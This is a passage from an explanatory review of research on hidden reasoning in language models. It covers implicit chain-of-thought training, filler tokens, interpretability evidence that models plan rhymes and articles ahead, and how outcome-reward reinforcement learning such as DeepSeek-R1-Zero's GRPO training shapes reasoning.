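Models can also learn to skip written steps without being given extra hidden steps to replace them. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the method of gradually removing written steps that Bai and colleagues later used for multiplication. Training removes the first few tokens of the working, then a few more, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. The smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 0% after answer-only training.

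Results on GSM8K were less consistent. Gradual removal raised accuracy from 13% to 30% for the same GPT-2 and from 38% to 51% for Mistral 7B. For Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that scored 74% with written steps, it raised accuracy only from 28% to 31%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, give a theoretical reason why hiding steps makes learning harder. In the parity task, when every pairwise product is written out, each new value depends on two earlier ones. If one level is missing and the hidden state doesn't supply it, the next value depends on four. In their simplified transformer, learning a value that depends on r others takes on the order of m^(2(r − 1)) examples, where m is the length of the context. With m = 16, that is 256 examples for a value that depends on two others and about 17 million for one that depends on four, ignoring constants and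 logarithms. Training the hidden states to match the missing values avoids this increase.

### Whether models use their hidden steps

High accuracy after staged training doesn't prove that the reasoning happens in the hidden steps. On ProsQA, a logic task in which the model must find a path through many misleading branches, Coconut reached 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. But when Hao and colleagues removed the written steps in stages and put nothing in their place, accuracy was still 95.5%. The hidden steps did matter on GSM8K, where accuracy was 34.1% with them and 21.6% without them.

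Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added overwhelming random noise to hidden states just before the answer. With a written chain of thought, this cut accuracy almost to zero. With a Llama model trained by the Coconut method, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from about 34% to 20%, so the model got many answers right without relying on the corrupted state. On ProsQA, noise made little difference to three of the four methods they tested. It did affect the fourth, which trains hidden states to match compressed versions of the written text. That method also scored near zero on GSM8K when they removed its hidden steps.

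Hao and colleagues suggested that hidden steps help with planning because one state can represent several routes at once. In one ProsQA problem, the most probable next node after the first hidden step had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a node on a different branch. Hao and colleagues compared this process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Cui and colleagues confirmed that a hidden state can represent several candidates, but found that the models did not search systematically, because they dropped some candidates before exploring them properly.

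Adding hidden steps has not steadily improved results. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), increasing Coconut's hidden steps from 6 to 21 left accuracy at 31 to 33%. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found that methods that worked when written solutions were under 100 tokens performed roughly 60% worse on tasks whose solutions ran to several hundred tokens or more. These methods were trained with worked steps, so the lack of worked steps can't be the only difficulty.

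### Filler tokens

A simpler way to give a model extra computation before it answers is to put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Each dot adds a position where the network can compute something that later positions can use. The dots help with work that the network can do in parallel. Unlike Coconut's hidden steps, they don't lengthen the chain of operations that the network can do in sequence, because they all pass through the same fixed number of layers.

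*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested extra hidden steps on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given pairs of digits such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, the model must say whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in both positions. Here the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. At one filler dot, the model can add the first pair to the second, at another it can add the first to the third, and so on. The next layer then checks whether a remaining pair completes one of these sums.

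A small transformer trained only on dots and answers scored about 71% on a harder version, no better than without dots. When half of its training examples instead showed all the sums of two pairs, it learned to solve problems with dots alone and reached 100% on slightly shorter lists. The worked steps had to suit parallel computation. In eight of nine runs, the model did not learn to use the dots from examples in which each step depended on earlier results.

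Some much larger models can use filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models chains of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asked for the value of 3da − 79. Filler tokens raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because those positions can't use information that comes later.

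Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate values, such as the 81 for da, from the activations at the filler positions. To test whether the model used these values, they copied the activations from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but different numbers. This changed the answer in 35% of cases and produced the first problem's answer in 6%. Even when the model didn't give the first problem's answer, that answer usually became much more likely. This is good evidence that the model uses the filler positions, although they clearly don't hold everything that determines the answer.

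Not all large models have this ability. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. Models that do have it could have acquired it from any part of their training, including the worked solutions in their pretraining text. The results therefore show that useful hidden computation can develop without anyone training filler positions to hold particular steps, but not that it can develop from answers alone. Brauer and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Goyal and colleagues in which adding pause tokens throughout pretraining improved performance, while adding them only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues introduced their hidden steps only in fine-tuning, so their models may have had too little time to learn to use them.

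### A network that learns hidden steps from answers

The clearest success from training only on final answers comes from outside language models. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising an answer. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a hidden state used as scratch space. Each round has three cycles, and in each cycle the network updates the hidden state six times and then the answer once. The network can run for up to 16 rounds, which gives it an effective depth of 672 layers.

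The five-million-parameter model trained on only about 1,000 puzzles and solved 87.4% of 423,000 new, difficult Sudokus. A similar network solved 85% of a set of hard mazes, a planning task of sorts. The training data contained no reasoning steps.

The main difference from Chen and colleagues' experiment is that Jolicoeur-Martineau's training gives feedback more often. Chen and colleagues applied the loss once, after all six hidden steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares the current answer with the solution after every round, and the next round starts from where the last one stopped, so the error signal never has to travel back through more than one round. How far the signal travels within a round also matters, since accuracy fell to 56.5% when gradients passed only through the end of the recursion.

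In an analysis that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an earlier network of this kind on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Feedback after every round raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the repeated updates within a round added only about three percentage points. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also identifies repeated feedback as a main contributor to performance on Sudoku and the grid puzzles.

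Sudoku answers are also much more informative than word-problem answers. A Sudoku solution has 81 cells, and the loss covers each one, so a half-right solution scores better than a wrong one. Solving one cell helps with the next, so the finished grid contains most of the intermediate results. A word problem's answer is a single number that gives almost no information about the 180 and the 240 that led to it. The Sudoku result therefore supports the claim that models can learn hidden reasoning from answers under good conditions, but those conditions include answers that reveal much of the working.

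### How far the failure extends

Chen and colleagues' finding holds for two models and two kinds of task, and it agrees with Hao and colleagues' earlier finding. It is solid evidence that training a small pretrained model only on final answers doesn't teach it to use a few added hidden steps. But both models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and Chen and colleagues list model size and the range of tasks among their study's limits.

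Larger models or more data might change the result. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers, given enough example questions and answers, learned to combine several facts without writing out the steps. Deng and colleagues' comparison includes MathGLM, a family of arithmetic models they list as trained without worked steps. MathGLM's accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with two billion.

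Reinforcement learning alone has not solved the problem. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that learned to use hidden steps in stages, then trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. The researchers found no evidence that the model relied on the content of its hidden steps before or after the reinforcement learning. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning had also brought little improvement to looped language models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. In its experiments, rewarding the whole sequence of hidden states worked better than rewarding only the last one.

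That fits the results on Sudoku, where the improvement came from spreading feedback over the computation. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) also describes a case in which answer-based feedback across repeated passes improved predictions without annotated steps. The failure therefore seems to come largely from giving a long hidden computation only one feedback signal at the end, and not from a general inability to learn hidden steps from answers. This is still a conjecture for language models solving word problems, because Chen and colleagues did not test feedback after each hidden step.

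## Signs of planning inside ordinary language models

Ordinary pretraining gives feedback far more often than the hidden-step experiments did, because every token has its own loss. Nobody labels the plan behind the text, but a model might still learn to plan if planning helped it predict what comes next. Researchers have looked for such plans in the activations of trained models and tested whether the models use them.

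### How later tokens train earlier computation

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant." When the model predicts "accountant", attention lets it use the activations it computed at "records", three words earlier. The loss on "accountant" therefore depends on those activations, and its gradient reaches the weights that produced them. If representing the idea of an accountant at "records" improves the later prediction, training strengthens that representation, even if it doesn't help predict "is".

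Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote out the whole training signal in this way:

- total gradient = the sum, over all pairs of positions i ≤ j, of the effect that the computation at position i has on the loss at position j

The terms with i = j train each position to predict its own next token, while those with i < j train it to help predict later ones. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, although many of the latter may be tiny. So next-token training rewards what helps with later tokens as well as what helps with the next one.

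Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each word from the actual preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. The loss on "accountant" can therefore train the model to represent that noun in advance, but not to write "an" before it. The loss on "an" itself trains that choice. The writer knew which noun was coming, so a model that anticipates the noun will predict the article better. Next-token training can thus teach a model to choose early words to suit later ones, because the people who wrote the text did so.

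### Preparation or by-product

Activations can also contain information about later words without the model planning for them. In a story set in a hospital, representing the setting helps the model predict the next word, and probably a word ten tokens later too. Wu and colleagues call such information "breadcrumbs". They call it "pre-caching" when a model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now.

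To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient into the hidden states of earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for making them useful to later positions.

The first experiment used a task that demands preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number. It usually has to repeat that number, but with probability p it must instead output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. Each sine is easy to compute at its own number's position, where it is useless, but computing all ten later is hard for such a small network. With p at 0.01, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary transformer learned to compute the sines in advance anyway and reached a scaled loss of 0.096. The myopic one reached 1.10,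 not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering 0.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context even though its training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs. But when they repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in the larger models.

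In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories and found a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues did, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Part of the difference may come from their version of myopic training, which also stops later losses from training the weights that turn earlier hidden states into something attention can read. Wu and colleagues let those weights keep learning. The small models learned simple grammar equally well either way, but more global information, such as how far into the story a passage came, seemed to depend on pre-caching.

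Rofin and colleagues also point out a third way seemingly useless information can arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something at positions where the result is immediately useful, it will tend to compute it at other positions too.

They then examined Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. They compared each of many internal features' effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. The features with the largest relative effect on later predictions were less useful than the others for reading off tokens up to five positions ahead. They should have been the most useful if models foresee later words mainly by pre-caching. This is good evidence that most of the foresight in ordinary text is a by-product of predicting the next token. The test averages over text that seldom requires much planning, so it provides little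 evidence about the rarer places where a writer has to prepare for a particular word, such as before a rhyme.

How much information the activations contain about tokens far ahead seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the computation before each output mostly concerned the next few tokens. When the task was to find paths, the computation contained much more information about distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

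### Reading a future word and changing it

Researchers often study what a model's activations contain by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts a future word from those activations. But a probe can succeed even when the model has no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, although the task requires no planning.

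In a more realistic test, Hanna and Ameisen gave a model the first sentence of a story and had it continue with a sentence that introduced an animal. As an earlier study had found, a probe could often predict from the activations at the end of the prompt which animal the model would choose. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story that had led to a different animal. If those activations held the decision, the model should have switched to the other animal, but it did so less than 10% of the time.

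They therefore set two conditions for hidden planning, both of which require an intervention to establish:

- Forward planning: an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whichever city came next.

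### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first strong causal evidence in a large language model came from Anthropic in March 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote:

> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

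The researchers had expected Claude to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the end. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. (A feature here is a pattern of activation that tends to occur with one recognisable idea.)

When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, dropping the comparison introduced by "like". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", taken from another poem, the line could end in "green" even though that didn't rhyme. This change had an effect only when made at the line break. Across 25 other poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about clouds and rain, it wrote "And all the world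 is wet and green".

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the intervention changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. They are weaker evidence of how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. The 70% figure shows that Claude can usually write towards a word the researchers inserted, but not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and "a biased sample".

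### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. In their main task, the model has to continue a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right article depends on a noun that the model hasn't written yet.

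The set had 353 descriptions that required "a" and 105 that required "an", so always writing "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored the two articles separately. Every model was right on more than 80% of the "a" cases. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%.

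Even the smallest models often produced the intended noun when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, so an inability to find the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a second task, the models had to say how many animals remained after some had left a group, using "is" if there was only one. Small models got the number right but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer but didn't use it early enough to choose the verb.

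To see what the models did internally, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", and they activated other features that favoured "an". Several interventions tested whether this mattered:

- Setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely in "an" cases that the model had got right.
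- Multiplying them by five greatly increased the probability of "an" in cases that it had got wrong.
- Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a".
- Multiplying randomly chosen active features by five didn't help.

The lack of effect on "a" makes sense, because "a" is far more common, so a model can write it by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an". Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have much of the same mechanism but activate it too weakly. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

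Much of the "accountant" features' effect on the word "an" passes through the intermediate features, rather than being direct. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the "accountant" features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and performance fell as often as it rose. Another possible explanation is that "an accountant" is in effect a single unit to the model, so that writing "an" is just starting the word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models showed the same pattern.

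The pattern didn't hold for every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun that follows, no model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the planning features had little effect because few were active. In Chinese, a number normally needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "head" in "forty head of cattle". Replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, but the test used only ten sentences.

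### Couplets in open models

Choosing an article involves planning only about one word ahead. Couplets test planning over a whole line, and the Qwen models did much worse on them than Claude. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found that it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and then found a word to match.

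Hanna and Ameisen could change that sound by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those of another couplet. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which met the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing the altered line, but it succeeded about equally often with both.

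The models did show some preparation over a few words. In some couplets that ended with "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the phrase was complete. Adding such a feature while the model wrote a simple story sometimes led it to write a phrase that suited the target word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that included the target word and was adapted to it.

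In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines of couplets with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line ending in "brick" with one about a house "enduring every trick". When this intervention pushed it towards the "rain" rhyme, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

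To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word without telling it to rhyme or intervening again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under the intervention, the models chose the new rhyme at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had changed to suit it. In all 23 models, a similar intervention on answers to questions also changed how often they wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

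The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both sets of results are compatible with weak planning over short distances that grows stronger in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered line helped beyond a continuing push towards the new rhyme, and that push may have been strong enough to hide a modest effect. Maar and colleagues' test could detect such an effect, but a line can pass it even if only the last two or three words prepare for the rhyme.

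Whether a model plans a rhyme ahead depends on more than its size. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently keep using the word they have to rhyme with and make little use of the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions.

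### Larger models in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary English. Anthropic reports that when the method was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the description included a plan to end with "rabbit" before the model reached that word. This suggests that the 2025 finding carries over to a larger model, but the method only decodes activations, so confirming this would take an intervention.

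*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does include interventions, but on hidden reasoning in general, not specifically on planning. It identifies patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For example, while the model counted to five, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of word patterns, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

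They then tried to change the model's hidden reasoning by training it to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and mostly reverted when the researchers removed the new internal patterns. The experiment concerned ethics rather than planning, but it suggests that training a model on the thoughts it expresses can also affect its hidden reasoning.

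### From the next word to an overall approach

The experiments on articles and rhymes are evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that a model can't learn to plan from finished text because the text leaves out the planning. Claude and the main Qwen models had further training after pretraining, which might have taught them to plan, but Maar and colleagues also found these effects in base models, which had only been pretrained. Base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the fully trained ones at choosing "an". Hardly any text explains why its author wrote "an" instead of "a", so the models must have learned to anticipate the noun mostly from finished sentences.

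Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming counts as planning, but it is a very easy case. The description has already determined the noun, so the model only has to use it to choose between "a" and "an". In a couplet, the first line fixes the rhyming sound and roughly where it must occur. But even a star graph requires a search for the right first move, and models without written steps manage only a few levels.

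High-level planning requires more, because the prompt doesn't specify the subgoals. To compute 37 × 48 as 37 × 50 − 37 × 2, a model has to think of that approach and judge it easier than the alternatives. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available as candidate rhymes, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each and picked the better one. A model that prepares well for a rhyme could still choose an approach to proving a theorem that won't work.

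The models also don't seem to have a general planning mechanism that carries over from one kind of problem to the other. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, first in common situations where planning clearly reduces the loss, and only after exhausting simpler ways to improve.

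Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing makes models slower to learn to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" receives no further penalty for it. Reinforcement learning, where the model must continue from its own "a", may create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

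## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had come to check its work and drop approaches that weren't working after reinforcement learning with outcome reward. If right-or-wrong feedback taught too little about reasoning, this training might make models better at guessing, but it shouldn't lead to either of these behaviors.

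### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage. Their reason, given in a supplement, is that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may not learn either. This resembles the first part of the hypothesis.

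The prompt asked the model to reason first and then answer, marking each part with tags. Two rules, with equal weight, set the reward:

- Accuracy: a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the code has to pass a set of tests.
- Format: the model earns a reward for placing its reasoning inside the tags.

The format rule encouraged the model to write something before answering, but neither rule depended on what the reasoning contained. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

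### Group relative policy optimisation

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts each time. A program scores them and computes an advantage for each one:

- advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at 37 × 48 end in 1776. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not.

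| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect, but a question that the model always gets wrong has none.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 updates, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

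An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Guo and colleagues point out that this prediction is especially difficult with long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing each response's reward with the group's average.

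### What changed during training

The run had 10,400 updates, each based on 512 attempts, or more than five million attempts in total. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%.

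Responses grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. After update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly checked its results, reflected on its reasoning and explored other approaches. To measure this, they counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Longer responses contain more of most words, so the count alone doesn't show that reflection made up a larger share of the text. The timing of "wait" is more informative. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000.

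One response became well known as the model's "aha moment". While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the beginning to reconsider its work. The published excerpt shows it repeating the same first step, squaring both sides, but doesn't show it finding a better idea.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason better from rewards for its answers. However, according to Guo and colleagues, its base model had already read a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so its pretraining had not consisted of bare answers. Some of the web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

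To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. It therefore didn't need examples from o1 or its successors to reach this score. But it had seen ordinary mathematical writing, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning can develop from answers alone.

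### Does outcome reward create reasoning or select it?

Later in 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training mainly selects reasoning that the base model can already produce. They compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the correct lines of reasoning were all present in the base model, and that training made them easier to sample but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

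A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model can solve only one.

Pass@k can also count lucky answers as successes. If flawed reasoning reaches the right whole number 1% of the time, a model has a 92% chance of at least one such success in 256 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times, and the researchers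 inspected some of the disputed cases themselves.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with outcome rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest for 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

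This is a good reply to the pass@k results on AIME, but it depends on the judge, a small model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The judge might be more lenient towards reasoning in a similar style. Programming answers can be checked without a judge, since a program that passes many tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k even at large k on most versions of a programming benchmark. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

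They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Suppose 6 of 16 attempts reason correctly and get the right answer, while 2 of the 10 flawed attempts get it by luck. Half the attempts are right, so each right one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. The sound attempts average 1, and the flawed attempts average −0.6. Training still reinforces the two lucky attempts, but it favours sound reasoning overall. This works only if the model's sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than its flawed reasoning does, which is usually true after pretraining.

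### The newest evidence

If outcome reward only makes probable solutions more probable, a sampling method might achieve the same gain without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used a method that approximates raising the probability of each response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. The method gave no consistent improvement on AIME. It also had trouble with long responses, 22% of which never reached a final answer, so the test doesn't fully settle whether making probable solutions more probable is enough to produce reinforcement learning's gain.

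Another experiment had the base model write each response, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at only about 4% of positions.

| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
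| The trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing those few tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered 35%, perhaps because it leads the base model into a more deliberate style. But most of the gain came from tokens borrowed later. In one problem, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, whereas the trained and combined models checked for it and answered correctly. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the gain.

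The 4% figure understates how much training changed the model's behaviour. The trained model took the whole text into account at every choice, and each borrowed token affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. Average response length nearly doubled, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

The combined method also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This supports Yue and colleagues' point that training can make some useful solutions rarer, but it doesn't establish their stronger claim that training adds nothing new.

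Whether training creates new abilities or selects existing ones depends partly on what counts as new. If a solution requires 20 important decisions, a model that makes each one correctly 70% of the time will get them all right about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per decision, it will succeed about once in three. Training may not have added any individual step that the base model lacked, but the trained model can regularly solve problems that the base model hardly ever solved.

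Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that changing the training can move the limit. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary outcome reward lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to problems that require new reasoning but produce no update because every attempt fails.

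Their alternative first samples up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model then writes worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the first model can solve, and the first model trains on these before returning to GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models, and single-attempt accuracy had also improved. The stronger model supplied some of the reasoning, so the gain doesn't come from outcome reward alone. But there were very few worked examples, which suggests that a model may need only a little help before outcome reward becomes useful on harder problems.

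### Why Qwen improved at Countdown and Llama barely did

The clearest evidence that a model's starting abilities matter comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same PPO training. Qwen began to write longer responses and improve after about 30 updates, and by update 250 it solved about 60% of the puzzles, while Llama reached only 30%.

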